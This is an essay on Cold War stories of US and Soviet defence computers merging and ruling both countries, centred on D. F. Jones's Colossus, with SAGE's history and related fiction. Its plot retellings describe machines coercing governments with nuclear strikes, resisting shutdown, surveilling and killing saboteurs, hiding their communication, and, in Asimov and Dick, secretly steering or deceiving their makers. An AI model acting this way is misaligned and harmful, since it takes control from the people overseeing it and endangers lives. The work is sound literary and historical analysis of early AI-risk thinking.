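# Cold War stories of American and Soviet defence computers joining forces, and their part in early thinking about AI risk

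## Deterrence and defence computers before 1970

Between 1950 and the 1980s, science-fiction writers and film-makers repeatedly told a story in which the United States and the Soviet Union each build a computer to guard against the other, and the two machines make contact, start to cooperate, and end up ruling both countries. The best-known version is *Colossus* (1966), a novel by the British writer D. F. Jones that reached cinemas in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. The story is also part of the early history of worry about artificial intelligence (AI), because it is about people who build a machine for their own protection and then cannot switch it off.

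Jones's first readers needed little explanation of the setting. They had lived through the Cuban missile crisis four years earlier, and newspapers had been covering radar chains and "electronic brains" for a decade. Much of this background is no longer widely known, and the story makes little sense without it.

### Striking first and striking back

Under mutual deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return, even after being attacked. A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens a war, and its most valuable targets are the enemy's nuclear weapons. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. A country whose weapons would not survive a first strike cannot deter one, however many it has. In a crisis, its leaders also have a reason to fire early, since they may lose any weapons they hold back.

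The way a country bases its weapons can determine whether an enemy gains by striking first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country keeps 500 bombers on 30 airfields. An enemy can destroy them all with 30 bombs, one on each airfield. If the country instead keeps 500 missiles in separate concrete silos, and each attacking warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it aims at, an enemy who fires one warhead at each silo still faces about 150 missiles. Those are enough to ruin any country, so the enemy gains nothing by striking first. The United States used this kind of reasoning when it decided to spread its weapons across silos, submarines and airborne bombers.

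Under an earlier American doctrine of "prompt use", which lasted for roughly fifteen years after 1945, the Air Force planned to watch for signs that Soviet aircraft were mobilising and, if the mobilisation went far enough, to bomb them on the ground. The historian of technology Paul Edwards described this doctrine in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), the transcript of a public talk he gave with two engineers. The United States had few nuclear weapons at first, and planners assumed they would have to use the weapons before an enemy could destroy them.

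Missiles then left much less time to respond to an attack. A bomber flying at 500 miles an hour needs ten hours to cover 5,000 miles, and its crew can turn back. An intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that carries a warhead through space to another continent, covers a similar distance in about thirty minutes, and nobody can recall it. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast may take fifteen minutes or less. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and by about 1960 both countries had a few ready to fire.

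Leaders would have had less than thirty minutes to decide how to respond to a missile attack. Early warning means the radars, satellites and computers that detect such an attack while it is under way. The large American warning radars of the early 1960s, in Greenland, Alaska and northern England, could detect a missile only after it rose above their horizon, about fifteen minutes before impact. Officers would need part of that time to check whether the echo was real and part to send orders to launch crews, which might have left a president five or ten minutes to decide. This short decision time led to proposals for launch on warning (firing one's missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed) and automatic retaliation (a second strike that a machine starts without a fresh human decision). It also made false alarms dangerous.

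### SAGE

The biggest defence computer of the period was part of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a network of radars and computers that the US Air Force built to find Soviet bombers and steer fighters and missiles towards them. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up for the purpose, the project began with the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. Soon afterwards George Valley, an MIT physicist, visited an American radar station and found leftover wartime equipment and barely trained operators. His committee worked out that a bomber could fly beneath the beams of the widely spaced radars and reach almost any American city. Closing the gaps would require many more radars and a machine to combine their reports as they came in. The computer manufacturers Valley telephoned dismissed him as a crackpot. He found a suitable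 machine at MIT called Whirlwind, which Jay Forrester's group had started as part of a flight simulator and which its Navy sponsor was about to drop.

In the finished system, radars detected aircraft and sent the detections over telephone lines to the nearest direction centre, a four-storey concrete blockhouse. The computer there merged reports from several radars into tracks showing each aircraft's position and heading, and drew them on operators' screens. An operator could point a light gun at a blip to ask for details or, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, to give the aircraft an identification number. People in an identification section decided whether an unknown track was hostile. A senior director assessed the threat, a weapons director chose what to send against it, and an intercept director supervised the chase while the computer calculated headings and transmitted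 them to the fighter. The computer then guided the fighter home.

SAGE automated the calculation but left the decision to shoot to people. When a member of the 1998 audience asked whether SAGE could launch weapons without human intervention, Les Earnest, who had designed parts of the system, said that it could not and that the order always passed through two levels of people. SAGE therefore had a human in the loop, meaning that a person had to approve each decision to use a weapon. Edwards added that the designers had contemplated a fully automatic version.

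Earnest's other recollections make the safeguard look less reliable. He led the team that checked whether Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile under SAGE's control, was safe enough to carry a nuclear warhead. Each launch site had two telephone lines to the computer. If both failed, a switching box amplified the noise on the dead line into a stream of random digits, and his team calculated that this stream would produce a valid firing command in a little over two minutes. An actual launch also needed a direction, a speed and an altitude within a set time, which noise would almost never supply, so the missile would rise to its firing position and then abort. Two weeks after his report came out, he said, a missile in suburban Washington did this without anyone having decided to raise it. He told the story four decades later, for laughs, but the mechanism is specific enough to take seriously.

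The first SAGE site, in New Jersey, began operating on 1 July 1958, and the network reached full deployment in 1963. Each direction centre had a duplicated IBM computer that weighed 250 tons and contained 49,000 vacuum tubes. One half ran while the other was on standby, and both were out of service together for less than four hours in an average year. Sources disagree about the number of sites and the total cost. Lincoln Laboratory counts 24 direction centres and three combat centres (regional headquarters above them), whereas Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a Harvard dissertation on the Air Force's command systems, counts 22 installations out of the 46 that the Air Force had planned in 1955. IBM puts the cost at around $8 billion and Volmar at about $11 billion, while Edwards gives only a range of $4 billion to $12 billion.

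The money probably bought little defence. In his first week, Earnest asked a radar specialist what the system did if an enemy jammed the radars, and the specialist said they shut it down. The Air Force put many of the centres on bomber bases, which Soviet planners would have hit first anyway. Even a working system would have had trouble, because defenders had never destroyed more than about 10 per cent of attacking aircraft, the rate in the Battle of Britain, and half a dozen nuclear bombers getting through would be a catastrophe. Missiles then made the question of stopping bombers moot. Volmar notes that the Air Force had closed five centres by the time the last one opened. The rest of the network stayed in operation until the winter of 1983–84.

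### The Soviet side

The stories depend on a Soviet machine equal to the American one, but there is little evidence of one. Air Force intelligence claimed in the 1950s that the Soviet Union was building its own SAGE, but Earnest said that it never materialised and suspected the claim was propaganda for the American budget. Edwards had the impression, from what he admitted was the only source he had found, that Soviet air defence was extremely decentralised, with local units firing at whatever they saw coming.

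*The History of Computing* (2020), a podcast, describes a ring of radar sites that the Soviet Union began to build around Moscow in the early 1950s, and links its early BESM computers to engineers who later worked on missile defence. In March 1961 a computer-directed Soviet test system in Kazakhstan destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead in flight. But the Soviet military built separate, unconnected networks for aircraft, missiles and satellites. Computers were also scarce. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), an article on a history blog, cites a count from January 1970 of 5,500 working machines in the Soviet Union against 62,500 in the United States.

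Soviet institutions also resisted connecting their computers. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computing pioneer, proposed that the armed forces share their computers with civilian economic planners; he lost his post and his party membership. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) describes several later plans for a national computer network to manage the economy, none of which was built. Western novelists could not have known most of this. They gave the Soviet Union an equivalent of the American machine because their plots required one, and perhaps also because American officials kept saying that the Soviets would soon have one.

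### What computers could do

The SAGE computer was among the most powerful machines of its day. James Wong, who helped write its software, recalled a main memory of about 69,000 words of 32 bits each, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than a single photograph on a modern phone. The first operational program ran to about a quarter of a million lines, and by some estimates the project employed a fifth of all the programmers in the world. The programmers wrote every rule the machine followed. It did not learn, had no model of the war it was helping to fight, and had no goal it could pursue in ways its programmers had not specified.

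AI research went on elsewhere, mostly in university and company laboratories, and its programs performed narrow tasks. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed in 1956, proved theorems from a textbook of formal logic. Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM improved through practice and in 1962 won a game against a strong amateur. IBM's Shoebox, from about the same time, recognised sixteen spoken words. In 1966, the year of Jones's novel, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in the user's typed sentences and turning those sentences into questions. A year later Richard Greenblatt's chess program entered tournaments against people and played at the level of an average club member. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could hold conversations in typed English, but only about a simulated table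 of coloured blocks.

Colossus, by comparison, converses on any subject, sees through deception, and forms plans that its makers did not give it. No program in 1970 could do any of these things, even badly. But early researchers' forecasts made the public think such machines were closer than they were. In the late 1950s, Simon and Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, so a novelist who placed a machine like Colossus a few decades ahead was no wilder than some of the experts.

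The link through which the rival machines in these stories exchange information had a better basis in fact. SAGE centres routinely passed data to their neighbours over telephone lines. This required engineers to agree every detail of the format beforehand, which they did not always manage. Earnest remembered that one contractor built the transmitter for the radio link to the fighters and another built the receiver, but the specification did not state which end of each number to send first. The two firms chose differently, and one had to redesign its equipment. Both were American firms working on the same project, whereas in *Colossus* machines from two hostile countries settle such details between themselves. The ARPANET, the military-funded ancestor of the internet, joined its first two computers in October 1969.

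### Edwards and the closed world

SAGE would probably have failed in a war, yet the Air Force went on to commission some two dozen computerised command systems modelled on it. Edwards explains why in the most influential account of what these machines meant. In *We Defend Every Place*, the opening chapter of *The Closed World* (1996), he argues that computers served Cold War politics in two ways. As tools, they made it practical to run military forces across the globe from one centre. As "icons and metaphors", they encouraged people to picture world politics as a system that somebody with enough sensors and screens could watch and manage. His "closed world" is the globe seen as a single stage, with nothing outside it, where every event is part of one struggle. He calls the language, techniques and fictions that supported this picture "closed-world discourse".

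In his examples, the computers worked better as symbols than as tools. In Operation Igloo White (1967 to 1972), the Air Force scattered sensors disguised as twigs and animal droppings along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. Computers in Thailand turned the signals into moving marks on a screen, guided jets to the right map square, and could release the bombs automatically. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. A Senate subcommittee reported in 1971 that the previous year's claim exceeded the number of trucks that the American embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The other side had learned to fool the sensors with tape recordings and bags of urine. The Computer History Museum's page *Paul Edwards* describes SAGE as "a dream, a myth, a metaphor for total defense". Earnest, an insider with no stake in the theory, remembered generals and congressmen touring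 the dim rooms of glowing blue consoles and coming away convinced that this was how to run a war.

Edwards includes fiction in his evidence and names *Colossus: The Forbin Project* among the films in which an all-seeing machine acts as the mind of the closed world. *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), an article in *Social Studies of Science*, applies the closed-world idea to the US Defense Department's current AI programmes. Edwards's argument is based on a reading of texts and institutions, so it cannot show how many people saw the world this way or whether computers led them to do so.

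Volmar objects on different grounds. He charges Edwards with factual slips, including confusing SAGE as a whole with the computer inside it, and he doubts that a shared vision explains why the system was built. He borrows the "garbage-can" model from organisational sociology, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move through a bureaucracy separately and are matched largely because they turn up at the same time. MIT had a computer and needed a sponsor, and the Air Force had an embarrassing gap in its defences. A RAND Corporation analyst who visited SAGE sites in 1963 reported a common saying that the system "was designed backward". Valley himself joked that anyone who believed SAGE had been accepted on excellence alone would buy the Brooklyn Bridge, a line that Rozee (2015) uses as an epigraph in *The Air Force Goes Digital*.

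Volmar's account of how SAGE began is more convincing than Edwards's, and Edwards's own description of Forrester looking for a new sponsor supports it. But a machine that the Air Force acquired partly by accident can still become a symbol, and Volmar accepts Edwards's general critique. Volmar also records that Hollywood prop houses bought the control panels as the centres closed, and that from 1966 pieces of SAGE appeared on screen as the computers of the future.

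## Colossus and Guardian, step by step

*Colossus* was the first novel of Dennis Feltham Jones, a Londoner who had served in the Royal Navy. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* gives his dates as 1918 to 1981 and mentions a claim that he was a commander throughout the Second World War. He would have been only 21 when the war began, so he probably reached that rank later. Hachette Australia, a publisher of the novel, gives a birth date one year earlier. Rupert Hart-Davis published the book in London in 1966, and Putnam published it in New York in January 1967. USC's *Colossus*, a University of Southern California page about the film, assumes that the machine was named after the wartime code-breaking computer at Bletchley Park. The British government kept that computer secret until the 1970s, so the shared name is a coincidence unless Jones had heard of it in the services.

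Universal Pictures filmed the novel from a script by James Bridges, who later co-wrote *The China Syndrome*. The director, Joseph Sargent, had made an early episode of *Star Trek*. In *Colossus*, a review for RetroZap, Jovial Jay describes how Sargent shot the computer room and the White House like a documentary, with people talking over each other and machine noise in the background. The film opened in New York in the spring of 1970 as *The Forbin Project*, and the studio restored *Colossus* to the title that summer. The Turner Classic Movies entry, *The Forbin Project*, identifies the machine on screen as the studio's payroll computer, but a more common story is that the manufacturer Control Data Corporation lent $4.8 million worth of equipment. Bridges changed names, places and the number of dead, but kept Jones's chain of events almost intact.

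### Switching it on

Charles Forbin, the scientist who leads the American project, has built Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains, to control the country's nuclear missiles and retaliate automatically. In the film the machine has its own nuclear reactor and a belt of lethal radiation around it, and more than 100,000 sensors feed it the world's radio, television and satellite traffic. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, a designer's study of the film's technology, notes that at the start Colossus can launch the missiles but cannot aim them.

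The President announces on television that the computer is in charge. He believes that a machine without emotions will never panic or lose its temper, and that an enemy can neither reach it nor escape its retaliation. In the novel he is also glad to be rid of the decision. Kirkus Reviews (1967), covering the American edition, singled out the boast that no human could touch Colossus, let alone turn it off.

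Until this moment the humans can still keep an off switch for themselves. Sci-fi Interfaces accepts most of the plot but doubts that engineers would make such a machine impossible to unplug. Deterrence does give them a motive, because a president could be threatened into using a switch, and a spy who got into the control room could use it too. In the novel, Jack Fisher, one of the senior mathematicians on the project, is a Soviet spy.

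In Jones's novel, Forbin tells the President about his misgivings. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) recounts a conversation in which an equally worried colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, and Forbin replies that non-scientists should be made to read it. The President dismisses his concerns, and Forbin goes ahead. In the film, Forbin seems as pleased with the machine as the President is.

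### The other system

The first thing Colossus does in the film is to send an unrequested message, "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM", with a set of coordinates in the Soviet Union. The director of the CIA admits that his agency had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project without knowing what it was. Soon afterwards the Soviet government announces its own computer, Guardian. (Summaries of the novel differ on whether Colossus or the Soviet government breaks the news.)

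Someone asks Forbin how Colossus worked this out, and he answers admiringly that it may be better built than they thought. The machine has found a secret that the CIA missed, which is the sort of thing its owners wanted from it. But on its first day, when it already controls the missiles, it has also done something its designer cannot explain. Its owners can no longer switch it off, but they could be more careful about what else they give it. Nobody suggests this, because the surprise has so far worked in their favour.

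### The link

Colossus then asks for a direct channel to Guardian, and Guardian asks its own makers for the same. Hachette Australia's synopsis treats the request itself as alarming, because the computer that Forbin built should not be able to ask for anything. In the novel, Forbin notices this but reasons that a defence computer might well want to know about the enemy's. In the film, the President agrees because he hopes to find out what the Soviet machine can do. According to TCM, each side takes precautions to protect its secrets and lets the link go ahead.

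The two governments could have refused the link, since neither needed it for defence. But refusing might not have saved them, because both machines already controlled their missiles and might have made their threats a few days earlier.

The exchange begins with the multiplication table, starting with "two times one is two". Arithmetic is the same in Moscow and in Colorado, so a machine that receives enough correct sums can work out which signal means "two" and which means "times" without a dictionary. Each further piece of mathematics adds to the signs the machines share. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Evil AI @ The Movies* notes that in the film Guardian is decentralised and Colossus centralised, and that they find their common language through calculus.

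Forbin says the machines went from multiplication tables to calculus in less than an hour. After a few hours, his staff have found a new statement about gravitation in the printout, along with a confirmation of the astronomer Arthur Eddington's theory of the expanding universe. The machines then switch to a language of their own, which no one in either country can read.

The people in the control room are amused at first, then amazed. When the President telephones to ask what the machines are doing, Forbin says that he does not know and that it is quite fantastic. He could have insisted that the machines use a speed and a code his staff could follow, and had the line cut if they did not. Instead he treats the printout as a gift to science, and by the time anyone wants to supervise the conversation, no one can follow it. The audience has to take most of this on trust, and Sci-fi Interfaces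 criticises the film for relying on Forbin to report the machine's intelligence without ever demonstrating it.

### Cutting the link

The President and the Soviet leader agree to cut the line together, mainly because they fear the computers may be trading military secrets. In the novel, both sides also worry that the machines have outgrown their specifications, but each government still sees the other as the real danger and the machine as a possible source of leaks.

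Jovial Jay describes screens in the film that show the computers trying one route after another around the break. When this fails, both demand the link back, and Colossus threatens to fire a missile at a Soviet oil field. The scientists could still restore the line and lose only the secrets, but they wait because they think Colossus is bluffing. They have some reason to think so, since they built the machine to prevent a nuclear war and it has never fired anything.

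Colossus fires at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires at Texas. Colossus's missiles point at the Soviet Union, so on its own it has no obvious way to hurt the Americans who cut its line, but Guardian's missiles point at the United States. Together the machines can punish both governments, and in the novel they refuse to shoot down the missiles in flight until they have the link back. The leaders give way. Sci-fi Interfaces notes that in the film the Soviet technicians said they had been trying to reconnect but could not manage it before the American missile landed.

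Both governments then lie about what has happened. In the film, the Soviet premier blames a meteorite for a destroyed town, and the President says a missile went off course during a test. The lies avoid a panic, but they also mean that only a small group of officials in each country knows there is anything to resist.

### Merger and sabotage

With the link restored, the machines begin to act as one. Forbin and the designer of Guardian (Kupri in the novel, Kuprin in the film) also try to work together, but more slowly. The computers discover their plan to meet in secret. Under threat of a missile strike on Moscow, Soviet agents kill Kuprin, whom the machines no longer need. Colossus orders Forbin home and has him watched day and night with cameras and microphones. In the film, the merged machine calls itself Unity and has the staff build it a loudspeaker and a voice.

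Forbin has one good plan left, which is to disarm the warheads. He cannot get into the mountain, but he reasons that Colossus has no power except its warheads, and people still maintain those. During routine servicing, crews could replace the parts that set off the explosion with dummies. To pass instructions to his colleagues, he tells Colossus that his fellow scientist Cleo Markham is his mistress and that humans need privacy in bed. Colossus asks how many nights a week he needs, rather than wants, and they agree on four.

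In the film the swap would take three years. Then the merged machine orders both governments to re-aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control. This gives the crews a reason to open up missile after missile, and the conspirators celebrate. Meanwhile, some of the programmers try a quicker method, a test program meant to overload the computer. It fails, and soldiers shoot two of the programmers, Fisher and Johnson, on the machine's orders.

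The swap fails too, though the bedroom ruse seems to have worked. Colossus has cameras in the silos and can watch the crews make the swap, so it does not need to overhear the plan. It lets them continue, and they take its silence for ignorance. In the sequel, Jones writes that Colossus had never been known to tell a direct lie but could be selective in what it said, which fits its conduct here.

Forbin's team might have done better to drop the overload program, since a failed attempt was bound to make Colossus more suspicious. But they were working in small groups under constant watch and couldn't discuss it properly, and three years under Colossus must have seemed a long time.

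### World Control

The machine now demands a worldwide broadcast and introduces itself as the voice of World Control. It offers "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It says war is over, because its makers built it to prevent war and it will not permit one. It promises to deal with famine, overpopulation and disease, and tells its listeners they will lose only "the emotion of pride". It sets off warheads that crews had tampered with and orders Forbin to oversee the building of a larger machine. The story leaves open whether anyone should accept this bargain.

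People can still withhold their labour. Colossus can launch missiles by itself, but so far it has needed human crews, builders and soldiers for everything else. A general refusal to work might have stopped it from growing, but the first people to refuse would have risked the destruction of a city, and they would have had to trust everyone else, in two hostile countries, to join them. Forbin himself can refuse only in words, answering "Never!" when Colossus tells him that in time he will come to regard it with love.

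### What happens to Guardian

The USC page instead says that shortly after the two data banks merge, Colossus "destroys the Soviet machine" and takes over both countries' weapons by itself. That would make it a different story, in which one side's computer wins the Cold War.

It is almost certainly a mistake. Jovial Jay writes that Colossus announces that it and Guardian are now one, TCM says the pair become a new supercomputer, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* ends its summary with the two in charge as a single entity. In the opening chapter of Jones's 1974 sequel novel, excerpted on BingeBooks' *The Fall of Colossus* page, Cleo remembers the days when the old Colossus "had merged identities with the Soviet Guardian". Both original machines are still running at that point, controlling weapons as outstations of their successor. The error is easy to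 explain, because the merged machine keeps the Colossus logo in the film, most people go on calling it Colossus, and Guardian's name drops out of the story.

### Where the book and the film part

| | Novel (1966) | Film (1970) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States of North America | United States of America |
| Date | The 1990s | Close to the present of 1970 |
| First missiles | The machines destroy both in flight, but the explosions kill thousands | Colossus stops the one heading for Texas; the other destroys a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town |
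| Punishment for the sabotage | A warhead explodes in its American silo, then a Soviet missile destroys Los Angeles | Warheads explode in their silos |
| Site of the next machine | The Isle of Wight, off southern England | Crete, with the removal of 500,000 people |
| Last word | "Never?" | "Never!" |

The first novel seems to be set in the 1990s, because it implies that the Tunguska explosion of 1908 happened about ninety years earlier. The sequel takes place five years later, but in the twenty-second century. Jones evidently changed his mind and never reconciled the two dates. Dellinger, who puts the whole trilogy in the second half of the twenty-second century, seems to have followed the later book. Jones was generally careless with numbers. Cleo is 35 in the first novel and 28 in the second, and his world of the 2100s has 4,145,273,646 inhabitants, close to the real figure for the mid-1970s.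 The film avoids the problem by naming no distant year, although *Colossus 1980* was one of its working titles.

Accounts of the film agree about the Siberian town but differ on how many explosions there were at the silos and how many people died. Jovial Jay counts one explosion and hundreds of dead. TCM describes missile sites blowing up in both the United States and Russia, and other summaries mention two warheads and thousands of dead. Two explosions, one in each country, is the better-supported version, and it fits the plot better because crews in both countries had been fitting dummies. The death toll is harder to settle. The machine says in its broadcast that it has had to destroy thousands of people, but that figure may include the Siberian town.

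The film's biggest change is that Bridges removed the destruction of Los Angeles. The city had about two and a half million people when Jones was writing, so the novel's Colossus kills on the scale of a war to punish one act of sabotage. Without this, the film's Colossus can credibly claim that it has killed thousands to save millions. The film's ending also leaves less doubt about Forbin's resistance. In the novel, he breaks down and begs Colossus to kill him, then vows never to love it, but Jones ends the book with the word "Never?" In the film, Forbin is still defiant at the end.

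### The sequels

Jones answered his own question mark in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), where Forbin is Director of Staff on the Isle of Wight, serving a far larger machine that the old computers designed. It has abolished war, famine and armies. It also sets birth quotas, and a region that exceeds its quota must hand over the same number of old, sick or insane people "for disposal". A growing Sect worships it as God. Forbin's wife Cleo and his colleague Edward Blake belong to an underground group, the Fellowship, which has no way to harm the machine until a radio message from Mars offers help. The Martians ask for a circuit diagram and a sample of the machine's input. After the Sect arrests Cleo, Forbin takes these to North America and returns with a mathematical problem, which Blake feeds to Colossus. Colossus begins to make mistakes in its speech and breaks down while trying to warn Forbin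 of a danger from space that it had been preparing for. The Martians are already on their way. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) they are revealed to be the living moons Phobos and Deimos, and they want half the Earth's oxygen as protection against radiation from the Crab Nebula. Losing that much oxygen would kill about a quarter of humanity. Forbin and Blake have the original Colossus in Colorado restarted to stop them, but it argues that the plan is in humanity's long-term interest, because people will need Mars as a refuge when the Sun expands. Forbin dies destroying the oxygen collector with the guns of an old-fashioned battleship. Colossus then negotiates a slower transfer that people can survive, and stays on as humanity's guardian until they can look after themselves. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction criticises the Martians and the cults for diluting the first book's warning, which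 seems fair. Still, in all three novels no human defeats Colossus without outside help.

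## Other versions of the story

George O. Smith, a radio engineer who wrote science fiction, published the short novel *Dynasty of the Lost* in an American pulp magazine in 1950, sixteen years before *Colossus*. Like *Colossus*, it has missiles and two hostile governments that suspect each other, and the two sides' computers join into one mind. Better-known writers used parts of the same idea over the next seventeen years, but they disagreed about how such machines would behave and whether people would be worse off.

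### Computers that steal themselves

Harry Vinson has spent eight years building the American Logic Computer. On the morning he plans to try it for the first time, he finds the hall empty. Someone has unbolted every rack overnight and left each nut beside its stud. At about the same time, Captain Jason Charless is on duty in a cave full of atomic missiles. He sees the doors open and two thousand missiles fly out one after another, while his control panel stays dead. He rides out on number 1,142, in the space where the warhead had been.

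Across an ocean, Narina Varada, the chief technician of the rival country's logic computer, watches small repair machines take hers apart and load it on to a ship. She assumes that Americans are steering them by radio, and Vinson assumes that her country has robbed him. They suspect each other's countries because each side's spies have already stolen the other's designs, which is also why the two computers are so alike. Smith never names the rival, and he gives its people a jumble of foreign features. But he describes the two countries as the greatest on earth and divides them by ideology, and the first Soviet atomic test had taken place less than a year earlier, so readers can have had little doubt that he meant the Soviet Union.

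The computers planned the theft themselves. Months before either was complete, their finished sections had begun directing the small machines that replaced burnt-out vacuum tubes. These machines built more capable ones, which built better ones still. In the Arctic, the machines connect the two computers, and the combined computer calls itself "Me". Smith is vague about how the two first made contact. Vinson finds small grey metal cubes wired into the controls of an aircraft he has captured and guesses that they use an unknown kind of signal, but he never confirms it because the electronic instruments he needs for the test are by then giving absurd readings.

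Smith passes quickly over what now looks like the cleverest exchange in the story. Varada mentions that the first problem her team gave its computer was the computer's own security. It got the answer wrong, and the team blamed this on its being unfinished. But the computer may already have been planning to leave, given what the merged machine later reveals about its preparations, and that would have been a good reason to answer wrongly. Smith doesn't say that it lied, and he may not have thought of it.

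The two governments send their air fleets north, and the fleets meet over the North Sea. No gun will fire, and when a pilot tries to ram the American general's plane, his controls steer him past it. The machine has released Charless as a messenger, and once he explains over the radio who the thief is, the two commanders join forces. They can no longer trust aircraft or warships, so half a million men march towards the Arctic building, but they have to stop at a channel of open water that the machine's ships keep full of grinding ice.

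In this story, the computer takes the weapons without anyone handing them over. The American missiles had a human officer at the launch panel, and the computer, which Smith describes as a kind of reasoning encyclopaedia, had no official connection with them. It never holds a city hostage, and the most it does with a missile is herd Vinson's aircraft. It doesn't need nuclear blackmail because it controls almost everything electronic that people might use against it.

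The machine has a grievance against people, and asks Vinson how they would feel if they became conscious and found that somebody had been breeding them to kill one another. It wants to fill the universe with its own kind, working together. It has hunted down Vinson and Varada because only they upset its plans, and it wants to know what they have that it lacks. Vinson tells it that a world without striving would stagnate. The machine decides that it lacks ambition, proposes a partnership between people and machines, and starts to read the couple the marriage service. It gives in quickly for something that has just beaten both superpowers. This outcome depends on the machine being open to argument, whereas Forbin cannot persuade Colossus.

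### Machines that keep the peace

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" came out at almost the same time, in the June 1950 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, according to Inventaire's catalogue entry for the story. It became the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). In the story, four enormous computers called the Machines plan the world's economy by 2052, one for each of four Regions. The quarrel between capitalism and communism has faded, a single Northern Region includes both North America and the former Soviet Union, and the Machines were not built as rivals. Each Machine uses the results of the other three as data, with no dramatic first contact, so a mistake in one would spread to all of them.

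Mistakes seem to be spreading. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a mercury mine in Spain is producing too little and a food plant in China has laid off workers. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who dislike taking orders from computers. He thinks they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their instructions, and he wants to ban the group.

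Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, argues that disobedience can't explain the errors. When an executive disobeys, the Machine adds this to its data for the next problem. It can then predict how far he will depart from its advice, and bias the advice so that he ends up doing what it wanted. Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. Several of them have led to a member of the Society losing his position, with as little harm to him as possible. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Calvin thinks the Machines apply it to humanity as a whole. Losing the Machines would do humanity more economic damage than anything else, so they protect themselves first.

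Calvin admits she is guessing. Nobody can inspect the Machines, because they were designed over ten rounds, in each of which a computer helped design a more complicated one. When Byerley asks a Machine about the steel, it replies that the matter "admits of no explanation", and Calvin takes this to mean that people would be unhappier if they knew. Byerley finds the idea horrible, but Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful, and Asimov gives her the last word.

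Asimov's Machines bring about an outcome fairly close to the one Colossus offers, with no war, no famine and no human say in the future. They do this by controlling the economy without announcing it. Whether secret control is better than an open ultimatum depends on how much a reader trusts the First Law, since the people in the story can check nothing else.

Philip K. Dick used a similar safeguard in a story about machines that really were built as enemies. In *The Defenders*, published in the January 1953 issue of *Galaxy*, the populations of both superpowers have lived underground for eight years, making weapons for robots, or "leadys", to use on the radioactive surface. Then American security officers notice that a robot fresh from the battlefield is not radioactive. A small party goes up to look, though the robots strongly advise against it, and at sunrise sees woods, farmhouses and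 a windmill.

The war stopped as soon as the people went underground. Since then, the robots have been destroying the weapons sent up to them and faking the news. In one workshop they photograph a table-top model of San Francisco in ruins, though they have repaired the real city and keep it ready for its owners. They explain that they looked for the war's purpose before continuing it, and found only that societies under strain need outsiders to hate. They say the hatred is wearing off, and that they meant to keep up the pretence until it was gone.

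The American commander first thinks that the Soviets have been tricked too and don't know it, so a hundred good men could hurry back and win. The robots have foreseen this and melted the tunnel shut. The Soviets had broken through months earlier and had also tried to resume the war. The robots leave the stranded Americans with some stranded Russians, who invite them to share a village.

The deception could work only if the robots on both sides took part, but Dick does not describe how they came to an agreement, a step that fills the middle of *Colossus*. The outcome is mild because the robots' makers forbade them to harm people, and even when soldiers shoot them they can only bluff. Dick later seems to have lost faith in such kindly machines. Mystery File (2023), a website about popular fiction, lists "The Defenders" as one of three stories behind his novel *The Penultimate Truth* (1964),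 in which a human elite fakes the war to keep the surface for itself.

### Wars by calculation

Two other stories of the 1960s have war computers but no merger. The first is Bova's *The Next Logical Step*, a very short piece in *Analog* for May 1962. In it, an American computer simulates wars in complete detail and plays the result into the user's brain through a helmet. Eight senior members of the General Staff have tried it, and all have either resigned or gone mad.

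A visitor from the CIA puts on the helmet and watches a routine exercise that begins with six enemy submarines in the Gulf of Mexico. New Orleans, St Louis and three air bases disappear, and within hours so do most of the world's capitals. Some secret missiles launch in automatic retaliation when a command post stops sending the signal that holds them back. After the missiles run out, the fighting continues, first with armies and then with armed gangs, and starvation kills most of the survivors. When the visitor asks what this has to do with espionage, the general answers that the enemy must get the plans for the computer, and quickly.

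Bova's story has no second computer yet, no link between machines and no takeover, and its computer has no goals of its own. Like the other writers, Bova assumes that two hostile powers would become safer if they saw the same facts. In Smith's story, spies copy the computer and each government regards the copying as a threat, whereas Bova's general hopes that spies will copy his. His plan assumes that Soviet officers would react as the Americans did, but a government that found the simulation convincing might also conclude that it should strike first.

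The *Star Trek* episode "A Taste of Armageddon", first broadcast in February 1967, has computers on both sides, but they remain tools. The planets Eminiar and Vendikar have been at war for five hundred years. To spare their cities, they have agreed to let computers calculate every attack and list the dead. Citizens on the list have twenty-four hours to report to a disintegration chamber. They go because failing to produce the dead would break the agreement and bring back real bombs. After the computers declare his ship destroyed, Captain Kirk blows up Eminiar's computers. Facing a real war, the two governments are frightened enough to talk.

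In this episode, people exchange attacks and enforce the results, while the machines only do the calculations. The story is mainly about deterrence. Neither planet has a strong reason to stop the war, because the treaty has eliminated the ruins and disease, leaving only victims who queue in an orderly way to be killed. Kirk restores mutual deterrence by making both sides fear war again. He gambles with the lives of people on both planets, and the script has the gamble succeed at once.

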